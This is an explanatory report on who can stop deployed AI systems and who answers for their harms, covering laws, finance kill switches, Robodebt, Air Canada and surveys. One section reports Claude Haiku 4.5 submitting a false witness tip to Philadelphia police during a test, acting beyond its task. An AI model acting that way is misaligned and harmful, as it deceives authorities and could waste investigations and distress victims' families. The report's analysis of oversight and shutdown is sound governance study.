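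Operators' duties can change quickly, as they did in Colorado. In 2024 the state passed the first broad US law on high-risk AI, which included duties to take care against discrimination and to assess risks. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 targeted the law as "excessive State regulation", according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In April 2026 an AI developer sued to overturn it, and the Justice Department joined the case on the developer's side. The governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, a few weeks before the original law was due to take effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

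The new law covers technology that materially influences "consequential decisions", which include those on jobs, loans, housing, health care and public benefits. It replaces the duties of care and risk assessments with notices and individual rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), operators will have to tell people when they are dealing with such a system, explain its role in plain language within 30 days of an adverse decision, let people correct wrong personal data, and keep records for at least three years. They must also provide a human review on request, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

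None of this obliges an operator to look for a fault that affects many people, or to halt a system that has one. Someone who gets a wrong rejection can have it reviewed, but the agent may make the same mistake with the next claim. An operator could still use the requests for review as a warning, since a sudden rise in successful ones would suggest a common fault. The law will also require developers to notify operators of material changes to the system. With such a notice, the benefits office could have avoided a week of wrong letters. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 must give an operator 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed before suing.

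Some state laws cover narrower uses. In twelve states, companies that offer companion chatbots must make clear that the chatbot is not a person and direct anyone who mentions suicide to crisis services. Perez found that none of these states requires the company to end the conversation. Under California's AI Transparency Act, by contrast, if a customer modifies a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out, and the customer must stop using the system.

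The AI Kill Switch Act would be the first US law to give a public authority power over a running AI system. Developers above certain levels of computing power and revenue would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. After a defined incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. The developer would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order would stay in effect in the meantime. The bill would also require preserving the model and its operating data. An ordinary operator would have no new duties under the bill, but could suddenly lose access to the model it uses.

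### Korea and Vietnam

Korea's emergency shutdown power dates from 2020, before the current generation of AI. The head of any central government agency can ask an organisation that develops or uses "intelligent information technology" to shut it down when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The organisation must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. The law applies directly to operators, but it would not cover a benefits agent that costs people money. Perez doubts the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole government and no dedicated body prepares to use it. A newer Korean AI law, in force since January 2026, lets a minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

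Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system. Operators must record the incident, report it and help with the repair. The authorities can also require a suspension. For systems already running when the law took effect, they can act on a risk of serious harm without waiting for an incident.

### Finance has the most developed rules

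Trading firms have used fast, automated systems for longer than most AI operators, and their regulators have written more specific rules. The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires a stockbroker to have controls that block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look like errors. With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep direct and exclusive control over these safeguards rather than delegate them to a customer or supplier. It must also review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

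EU rules on algorithmic trading require firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the markets they are connected to. A firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, since it could not otherwise stop one algorithm and leave the rest running. Compliance staff must at all times have access to the kill function or be able to contact someone who does. Someone designated by senior management must approve each new algorithm before the firm uses it.

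The same rules require monitoring systems to raise alerts within five seconds of the event. An algorithm that repeats its strategy more than a preset number of times must switch off automatically and stay off until a designated staff member switches it back on. The AI Act has no equally precise rules on detection or restart.

Part of the reason is that trading is easier to regulate. Orders pass through a few known connections, and a limit on their value makes sense for any stock, but a limit that suits a benefits agent would be useless for an AI system that reads X-rays. The kill function also has the same shortcoming as other stops, because it cancels waiting orders but does not reverse completed trades.

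Banks have similar experience with models that estimate risk. US bank supervisors set the pattern in 2011 with guidance that asked banks to keep an inventory of their models and have each model challenged by people who did not build it. Those people needed the skill to find problems, an incentive to look for them, and enough influence to get changes made. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its own model risk principles to large banks since May 2024, with more attention to AI. The principles cover the inventory, governance, development and independent validation of models, and what a bank should do when a model performs badly, such as restricting its use. The auditor at the benefits office does much the same job as an independent validator, though no supervisor requires the office to have an auditor.

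### Standards, and what an auditor would ask to see

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 is voluntary. Under GOVERN 2, it advises organisations to document who is responsible for AI risks, train those people and have executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. MANAGE 2.4, the provision closest to shutdown authority, calls for mechanisms, with assigned responsibilities, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. MANAGE 4 covers what happens after deployment, including monitoring, appeals, incident response, recovery and communication with affected people. An operator could base all five decisions on these headings, but it would have to set every limit and name every person itself.

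ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and an organisation can pay an outside body to certify that it complies. The certificate covers the organisation's procedures rather than any single AI system. The standard mentions rollback plans, turning features off and human authority to override a system's decisions, but only in an annex of guidance. Perez concludes that none of these passages requires a system to be stoppable, so a customer should not accept the certificate as proof that a system can be stopped.

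The Australian government's technical standard gives agencies detailed steps for retiring a system, and Singapore's framework is the most specific on agents' identities, permissions and logs. Neither country had a binding AI statute in July 2026, according to Perez. But a supplier is legally required to follow such documents if a customer writes them into a contract.

An auditor who drew on all these sources might ask the benefits office for the following.

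| Decision | What the auditor would ask to see | Where similar requirements appear |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | The signed statement, every later change, and the provider's instructions | EU AI Act; NIST framework |
| Data and tools | The permissions the agent actually has, next to the approved list; the last test of those limits | Singapore's framework; EU trading rules |
| Failure | The limits, with the date somebody set them; audit results; every alarm that did not lead to a stop | NIST framework; bank model guidance |
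| Stopping | The names and the rota; the last drill, with times from the mail server; the conditions for a restart | EU AI Act; NIST framework; EU trading rules |
| Public answer | Notices to claimants; complaints and replies; incident reports, with the time staff learned of each incident | EU AI Act; Colorado's law |

The auditor should check some of this in person, because a rota can list an employee who left in March, and perfect documents can describe controls that nobody has connected to the agent, as with Knight Capital's $2 million limit. Asking a randomly chosen caseworker how to hold the letters takes only a few minutes. The auditor could also trace one stop from the past year through the records, from the first warning to the restart. If there were no stops or held batches of letters in that time, the auditor should look closely at the alarms.

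### Seven out of forty

In a survey dated October 4, 2026, Perez found that seven of forty AI laws, standards and company frameworks contain a binding requirement about stopping: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and Vietnam's law. Only the EU Act, the older Korean law and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop an AI system in operation. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or ending one customer's use.

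None of the forty laws and frameworks fully settles how several firms should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve, and when the system may run again, though a few cover part of this. One set of Chinese rules, in force since July 2026, requires a provider that stops a chatbot service over a major security threat to keep the records. The EU Act requires companies to notify one another, but does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. Perez observes that the Act sets the order in which companies are told, but not the order in which they act.

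The count depends on the selection rules. The survey includes instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI and leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving or hiring. The finance rules, with their kill function, are therefore not among the forty, and neither is the White House memorandum for federal agencies. The survey counts laws not yet in force, but not bills or measures against a single user. It might not cover every country.

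The denominator is also questionable. Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots that address the same problem in similar terms. If they counted as one, the result would be seven out of 28. Five more are voluntary commitments by AI companies, which could hardly contain a legal duty. "Seven out of forty" therefore somewhat understates what the law requires. The finding about coordination, evidence and restart is more robust because it doesn't depend on how many similar laws the survey includes.

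### Should the law go further?

One argument for stricter law is that small operators have little bargaining power. A small benefits office can't make a large provider promise to halt a model within minutes, save its logs or give warning of an update, but a law can require this of every provider. Another argument is that operators have little reason to act without a legal requirement, because other people bear most of the harm. Perez would require whoever controls each point where an agent can be halted to keep that ability working and to use it when an authority orders a stop.

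One argument for leaving this to firms is that the head of claims knows better than a legislator what an ordinary week of errors looks like. Rules can also become outdated. Article 14 describes a stop button on a single system, but an agent may run across several companies' computers, and an operator could comply with the wording while the agent's scheduled letters still went out. Detailed rules are also hard to comply with. The European Union gave late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected as reasons for its delay. That burden would be heaviest for small operators, some of whom might give up useful systems or hide them.

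There is little direct evidence for either side, because no country has enforced a broad duty to stop AI systems for long enough to compare the results. The evidence from finance is mixed. The market access rule was already in force when Knight Capital lost 460 million dollars, and it did not prevent the loss. But it did allow the SEC to penalise Knight for limits that were not connected to its trading system, and it gave other brokers a reason to check theirs.

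The finance rules also suggest a compromise, since they require a firm to have limits, a working way to stop the system and somebody available to use it, but mostly let the firm choose the limits. A similar law for AI could apply to systems that make or shape important decisions about people. The operator would have to write down its limits before deployment, name the people who may stop the system, test the stop every year and keep the records. Providers would have to support the test. Turning the agent off for half a day would cost the benefits office about 1,500 euros in overtime, which is less than a doubled error rate costs claimants in a day. The office would still decide how many wrong letters are too many, but an auditor could check what limit it had set and whether it kept to it.

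## Who answers to the public when a deployed system does harm?

When a publicly accountable benefits office does harm through an AI agent, it has to disclose the harm, explain it, repair it and accept the consequences. After the week of wrong letters, the office could correct its records, restart the agent and tell nobody. Some claimants would wonder why their money was late, but few would guess that an AI agent had misread a tenancy form.

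### Four duties

Disclosure begins before anything goes wrong, because claimants who don't know that an agent sorts their claims have no reason to suspect it. Some governments keep public registers of the automated systems they use. Britain requires central government departments to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public, and the EU's AI Act will require public authorities to register most of the high-risk systems they run. Departments can neglect these registers. In November 2024 the *Guardian* reported that no Whitehall department had registered an AI system since Britain made registration mandatory. Registers are also more useful to journalists and lawyers than to claimants, who rarely look at them. A short notice on each letter, with a phone number, is more likely to reach claimants.

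After a fault, the office also has to tell the people it may have harmed. About 115 of the 1,500 claims with the tenancy form contain errors, but staff need 75 hours to find out which ones. The office should write to all 1,500 claimants on the first day. Most will worry unnecessarily, but anyone whose rent is due on Thursday can ask staff to check their claim first. The office should also send an incident report to the provider and the supervising authority, even where the law doesn't require one, because other offices may be using the same model.

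Different people need different explanations of the same failure, and "the system made an error" is too vague to help either a claimant or a legislative committee. The claimant needs to know that the agent misread page two of the tenancy agreement and asked for a document the office already had, while the committee needs to know who approved the agent and why five days passed before anyone stopped it.

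Appeals are the usual remedy, but they help only the people who appeal. If one in ten of the 115 appeals, the office corrects about 12 claims and leaves more than 100 wrong. It therefore has to look for the other wrong claims itself and pay the late fees its mistake caused.

Consequences should come from a court, a regulator or a legislature, because an office that chooses its own penalty will probably choose a light one. They can't fall on the agent because, as Chief Executive's *Who Is Accountable When AI Fails?* points out, a model cannot face any real consequence or apologise. The article suggests that companies ask who can put things right rather than who is to blame, since people who fear for their careers may avoid ambitious work. They may also hide faults, which is worse for claimants. An office can reduce the temptation to hide faults by punishing concealment much more severely than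 honest mistakes. But it still has to assign some blame, since some failures continue only because people in authority let them.

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clear example of a deployed system that did harm. The Department of Human Services developed it to recover overpaid welfare benefits, and it ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The scheme used a simple calculation rather than AI, so nobody could blame its failure on an opaque model.

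The program divided a person's yearly income from tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. This method, called income averaging, works only for people who earn the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, wrote in The Conversation that it was unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time hours, especially students.

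Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000. The student then loses the job, claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights, and correctly reports no income. Averaging spreads the earnings over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the calculation produces an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, even though the student owes nothing.

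Before Robodebt, staff treated a mismatch with the tax records as a reason to investigate, often by contacting the employer. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips more than five years old.

### Why nobody stopped it

In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was in charge of welfare policy, advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, a legal magazine. Cameron Brown, a former director at the department, told the Royal Commission that the advice was "as definitive as I've ever seen". But SBS reports that a lawyer from the department said it had not shared the advice with Human Services, which was proposing the scheme.

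*Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes doubts within Human Services too. Tenille Collins, an assistant director, had reservations because nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. Another official, Jason Ryman, agreed with her but felt time pressure to push it forward.

The proposal then went to Cabinet with a statement that it needed no new legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, had earlier received advice that it did. The Royal Commission found that Morrison should have asked why the advice had changed and, by not asking, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected that finding.

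The scheme's results should have led the government to end it. It faced heavy public criticism by late 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from APRA, Australia's banking regulator, but the government kept it for three more years. Recipients who appealed could win, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* mentions numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. But each decision dealt with only one person's debt. The department did not appeal to a higher body, whose ruling might have applied to everyone, and it kept using income averaging for other people.

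The Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, blamed much of this on officials who wanted "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". In her preface, reproduced in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, she describes dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and says outside checks such as the Commonwealth Ombudsman were ineffective. Some public servants told the inquiry they felt silenced when they raised concerns, and several left. The government had also counted the expected savings in its budget, so anyone who ended the scheme would have had to find the money elsewhere.

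The lawyers at Social Services knew that averaging was unlawful but had no power to stop another department's scheme. Ministers had that power but didn't ask the obvious questions. Call-centre staff heard from people with false debts every day but could only pass on complaints.

### Who paid for Robodebt

The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that it recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, about A$2,000 each on average. Mothers told the Royal Commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

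The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in November 2019, and the government agreed to an A$1.2 billion settlement the next year. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only about A$112 million, or less than A$300 a person, was compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, after the victims' lawyers argued that the Royal Commission had uncovered evidence that officials knew the scheme was unlawful.

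Taxpayers bear those costs. The consequences for individual officials were milder and came late. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct a total of 97 times. It named two former department heads, but it could penalise only people who still worked in the public service. The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate them but later reversed that decision. Its report on the six, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), came out more than six years after the scheme ended.

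The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, some of which would help with disclosure and explanation. It recommended that agencies tell people in plain language when they automate decisions, give them a clear route to a review, and let independent experts examine the rules behind the system. An expert who saw the averaging rule in 2015 could have found the flaw with simple arithmetic. An AI model has no such readable rule, so experts would need audit results and a chance to test it.

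### Air Canada and its chatbot

On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the refund within a week. The airline refused because its actual policy, on another page of the website, excluded requests made after travel.

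When Moffatt sent a screenshot in February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted within three days that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot. Air Canada had disclosed and partly explained the mistake, but it wouldn't pay for it and instead offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. According to the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada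 was responsible for everything on the website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one page against another.

The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the fares. With interest and fees, the total was C$812.02.

Small-claims decisions don't bind other courts, and Air Canada argued its case badly, relying on contract terms it didn't produce. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care, so an airline that could show that it regularly tested its chatbot against its own policies might have a defence. But it would be defending its own conduct, and could no longer argue that the chatbot was a separate party.

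A larger case followed in July 2025, when the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general. The state alleged that Earnest had not properly tested its AI lending models for unfair results, which put Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants at risk of worse terms or rejection. Earnest also had to adopt written rules for its models and test the models regularly. The state needed no special AI law because existing rules on lending and consumer protection covered the lender's decisions.

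### The order against Rite Aid

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went further with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and barred it from using facial recognition. From 2012 to 2020, according to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid used the technology in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches and sometimes matched customers with people whose alleged offence had happened thousands of miles away. Acting on these matches, employees followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police, sometimes in front of friends or family.

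According to the complaint, Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it or ask its suppliers whether they had tested it. It kept no count of false matches, which were more common in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas. It also did not tell customers about the system and discouraged employees from mentioning it.

A federal judge entered the settlement on February 26, 2024, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*. It bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and requires the company to delete the images and any algorithms it built from them. If Rite Aid later uses a similar biometric system, it must notify people when it acts against them based on the system's output, investigate their complaints and reply in writing. The chief executive must certify compliance every year.

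Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition* reports that Rite Aid disputed the allegations and described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores that it had ended years earlier. The ban therefore had little effect on the company, which closed its last stores in 2025. The order also provided no money for customers whom staff had wrongly accused. The order is more useful as a warning to other retailers, since it sets out what the regulator expects of them.

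### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a message through the Philadelphia police department's website for unsolved murders. The message claimed that the sender had seen "someone matching the description" near the scene and asked the police to get in touch. The model sent it during the Anthropic test whose instructions had not ruled out form submissions. Anthropic was running the model itself, so all four duties fell to Anthropic.

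The police system marked the false tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable and demanded stronger safeguards. It also said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

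The delay lasted 81 days, and Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72. A phone call on the day of discovery would have shortened the delay by only nine days. An operator can't disclose what it hasn't noticed, so its duty to disclose includes a duty to check what its systems have done. A daily list of every form that the company's models had submitted to outside websites would probably have revealed the tip the next morning.

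Anthropic judged the impact of this and its other cases to be minimal, notified each agency involved and briefed the White House. It was right about the outcome, but only because of a spam filter it didn't control. With a different filter, a detective might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist.

*AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that police officials later met company representatives. Public criticism and a meeting are mild consequences, which seems about right. Mandatory incident reporting laws cover far graver events, so Anthropic probably published the case by choice. A heavy penalty would encourage other developers to keep quiet about their own incidents.

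### Does naming one person create a scapegoat?

Two departments and several ministers shared responsibility for Robodebt, and it took years to establish who had done what. An operator could avoid this by naming one person in advance who answers for the system. But that person may take the blame for something they couldn't control.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) points out that it protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

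One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room appeared to show that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators then reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. The official inquiry criticised their actions, though it also blamed poor training and a confusing control room. The operators did control the cooling pumps, but they lacked correct information.

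The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 is harder to judge. An Uber self-driving test car struck her while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away from the road. Vasquez could have braked, so she deserved part of the blame. But Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and reduced the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

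The caseworkers at the benefits office could end up in the same position. If they have less than three minutes to check each rejection, their signatures make them look responsible for decisions the agent made. Vincze uses the term "accountability theater" for review by someone without the time, training or authority to challenge an AI system.

### The case for naming someone

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had often escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Britain responded with the Senior Managers regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and was later extended to most financial firms. Regulators approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out what that manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager, but it has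 to show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The original legislation required managers to prove that they had taken such steps, but the government announced in October 2015 that it would drop this rule, and Parliament removed it in May 2016.

Regulators have already applied the regime to technology. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The regulators fined the bank 48.65 million pounds. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, 81,620 pounds for failing to make sure that TSB properly managed the supplier behind the new system. Abarca had not built the system, but he was responsible for overseeing it and could have demanded better evidence that the supplier was ready. The regulators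 held the bank responsible as well as Abarca, and fined it far more.

Evidence on the regime's wider effects is encouraging but weak. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour. But firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and the survey had no comparison group. Regulators have fined only a few senior managers under the regime, perhaps because managers have become more careful or because cases are hard to prove. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed reducing the regime's administrative burden while keeping senior managers accountable for their own areas.

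With a written statement of responsibilities, people at least know in advance whom to ask. If one official had been answerable for Robodebt's legality, that person would have had a strong reason to request the 2014 legal advice.

### Authority and information

Elish worries about people who are blamed for failures they couldn't control, and the Senior Managers regime is aimed at people in charge who escape blame. Both positions are compatible with holding a person accountable for a failure to the extent that they had the authority to prevent it and the information to foresee it.

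"Information" has to include what the person could have found out with reasonable effort. Otherwise directors would be safest if they read nothing and asked no questions, as happened among those in charge of Robodebt. Under the reasonable steps test, a head of claims who skips the audits can't plead ignorance of the error rate, but wouldn't be to blame for a model change the provider kept quiet about if they had read the audits every day.

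Under Australia's guidance on *Accountability*, government agencies should similarly consider what a decision-maker needs to know about the AI system's abilities and limits, whether that person can override or disregard its output, and what records to keep of their reasoning.

Perez notes that the EU's rule on stop buttons leaves open who is accountable if no one acts in time. Sometimes nobody has both the information to see that a system should be stopped and the authority to stop it. The people who set up such an arrangement should probably answer for the gap. If an auditor can see a fault in an agent but has no power to halt it, the director who withheld that power is accountable for the delay.

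Before the agent starts work, the office can ask each person to read what they will answer for and to sign only if they have the authority and information listed next to it.

| Who | Answers for | Authority | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | The approved uses and limits; the office's account to the public and the legislature | Approve, restrict or end the agent's use; pay compensation | Monthly error rates; every stop, and every alarm without one; legal advice in full |
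| Head of claims | Daily operation; finding and correcting harmed claims | Stop the agent; assign staff to recheck claims | Daily audit results; complaints; notice of any change to the model |
| Auditor | The quality of the audits; reporting what they show | Stop the agent; report directly to the director | Complete logs; copies of complaints |
| Caseworker | Each rejection they approve | Overrule the agent without giving a reason | The claimant's documents, and ten minutes to read them |

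A caseworker who gets three minutes instead of ten should be able to refuse to sign, and the person who set the staffing level then answers for the rejections. Likewise, if the provider won't promise in the contract to give notice of model changes, the head of claims lacks something on the list, and the director has to answer for renting the model on those terms.

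## Do organisations have this authority, and are harmful systems stopped?

The benefits office has decided who may stop its agent and who is accountable for it. The best evidence on how many real organisations have done the same comes from surveys in which people describe their own employers.

### Four surveys from 2026

ISACA (2026), a professional association, polled more than 3,400 people worldwide who work in IT audit, governance, security and privacy. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports a survey of 500 leaders at US technology companies with at least 5,000 employees. Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) covers 950 senior business leaders in ten industries, and Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) covers 230 US banking professionals.

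| Sponsor | Question, in short | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| ISACA | How quickly could you halt an AI system after a security incident? | 56% don't know; 32% within an hour; 7% would need longer |
| ISACA | Do you have a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems? | 12% have one and test it regularly; 39% don't know |
| EY | Can your AI governance leaders halt an important project that fails safety or ethical rules? | 50% yes, independently; 42% only if the board or chief executive steps in |
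| Grant Thornton | Do you have a tested response plan for AI incidents? | 20% yes |
| Wolters Kluwer | In which of four areas of AI incident response is your bank least prepared? | 38% reporting failures to regulators; 34% kill switches |

The 56% in ISACA's poll said what they themselves didn't know, and a privacy specialist may not know a figure that the company's engineers could give at once. The result therefore doesn't mean that 56% of organisations are unable to halt their systems. But companies turn to the professions ISACA polled when a system fails, so their ignorance is more worrying than that of ordinary staff. In ISACA's separate results for 681 people in Europe, 59% did not know.

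Many of the 32% who said they could halt a system within an hour must have been estimating. According to ISACA, only 12% of respondents have a shutdown process that their organisation tests regularly, so at least 20% of respondents gave that answer without regular tests to support it. Such estimates are easy to get wrong. In the benefits office's drill, the technical steps took 70 seconds, but people needed 26 minutes to notice the fault and order the stop.

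EY's result is more encouraging than Wallace's view that nobody at most large companies has the authority to stop an AI system. The two are partly compatible, because EY asked about cancelling projects, which is different from switching off a system that customers are using. EY also reports that 52% of department-level AI initiatives run without formal approval or oversight, and governance leaders can't halt projects they don't know about. EY's margin of error of four percentage points covers only sampling error, not the possibility that executives overestimate the independence of the people below them.

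Survey answers depend on the respondent's role. In Grant Thornton's *A widening ‘AI proof gap’ is emerging*, 39% of chief information and technology officers said their workforce was fully ready for AI, compared with 7% of chief operating officers. The firm says its results reflect respondents' perceptions and are not an audit.

Most companies in Grant Thornton's survey have at least begun to plan for an incident. According to Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit*, 48% have a written but untested plan, 29% are developing one and 3% have none. Manufacturers are the least likely to have a tested plan. Only 7% do, according to Grant Thornton's *Manufacturing insights 2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), although that is about seven people in a sample of about a hundred.

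The Wolters Kluwer result is the easiest to misread. Each respondent had to choose the one area in which their bank was least prepared. A well-prepared bank still had to choose something, and a bank without a kill switch could have chosen regulatory reporting because it was even worse at that. The 34% is therefore the share of respondents who chose kill-switch protocols as their bank's weakest area, not the share of banks that lack a kill switch. Yet Wolters Kluwer (2026) wrote in its press release that these respondents had said kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". American Banker's headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, went further by adding the two most common answers and presenting the total as a share of banks.

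All four sponsors earn money from the problem they describe. ISACA sells courses and credentials in AI audit, security and risk, EY and Grant Thornton sell advice, and Wolters Kluwer sells compliance products. This can influence which questions they ask and which answers they headline, though it doesn't make the numbers false. The survey question for bankers had no option for well-prepared banks, so the results could only be unfavourable.

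The surveys indicate that few organisations regularly test whether they can stop their AI systems. ISACA's 12% and Grant Thornton's 20% are both low even though the surveys put different questions to different kinds of respondents, and people have little reason to deny tests that their organisation carries out. It is much less certain how many organisations have given somebody real authority to stop a system, because respondents did not have to show evidence such as a document or a drill.

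### What happened to 1,213 harmful systems

Perez avoided the problem of self-reports by studying what happened to systems that had already done harm. Perez took 1,480 entries from the AI Incident Database, used 80 to develop the classification rules, and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. For each incident, the models read the database's summary and up to eight news reports, then recorded what had stopped the system and what could have stopped it. Perez resolved disagreements between the models with rules fixed in advance and personal review. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

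Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these cases, or 80%. Perez doesn't count a withdrawal after the harm is complete as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then went back to its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez still counts the robot as not stopped.

In the other 241 incidents, people or institutions usually stopped the system. Private decisions accounted for 76 of the stops, including Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay. Government bodies ordered 58, including California's suspension of Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars. Courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud companies cut off 34 systems. A built-in technical mechanism, the closest thing to a kill switch, stopped only 32.

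A system in this count may have been stopped very late. Perez lists Robodebt among the court-ordered stops, although the scheme ran for more than four years and the government abandoned the method before the court ruled. The study therefore shows whether somebody stopped a system, but not whether the stop came in time to help most of the people affected.

The database also contains only publicly reported events. If a caseworker at the benefits office holds a bad batch of letters and the head of claims fixes the fault, no journalist will write about it. If organisations had quietly stopped another 2,000 faulty systems over the same years, the share of harmful systems stopped would be 70% instead of 20%. Nobody knows how many unreported cases there are, so the 80% describes only publicly known failures.

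This selection probably undercounts successful built-in stops the most. When an automatic cut-off works perfectly, there is often no harm to report, whereas courts usually get involved after harm has become public. The figure of 32 out of 241 is therefore weak evidence that technical stops are ineffective.

### What could have stopped the others?

Perez asked whether a stop would have been feasible in the 972 incidents that had none. In 340, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but something needed for it was missing. Perez classified none as impossible to stop, but this is weak evidence that all of them could have been stopped, because a coder can nearly always imagine a future technology that would have helped.

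Perez concludes that in 506 of the 632 incidents, the means to halt the system existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require its use. One example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. US courts used it for years in bail and sentencing decisions despite documented inaccuracy and racial bias, and no institution had the job of reviewing or withdrawing it. In the other 126 incidents, the technology to halt the system was missing. In 2016, for instance, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white lorry trailer from the bright sky and drove under it, killing the driver.

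"Missing authority" is ambiguous because a company can usually switch off its own system even if no law obliges it to. Such a stop could count as available, because the company could do it, or as absent, because nobody could force the company to. The two models disagreed on this boundary in 273 of the 972 incidents. Where no other rule applied, Perez counted the stop as available, so the figure of 340 may be too high. Either way, in many of the 506 incidents no outsider could force a stop, which doesn't show that the operator's own staff lacked the power to stop the system.

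The result reverses for physical harm and for agents.

| Incidents | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Systems that are not agents | 467 | 71 | 87% |
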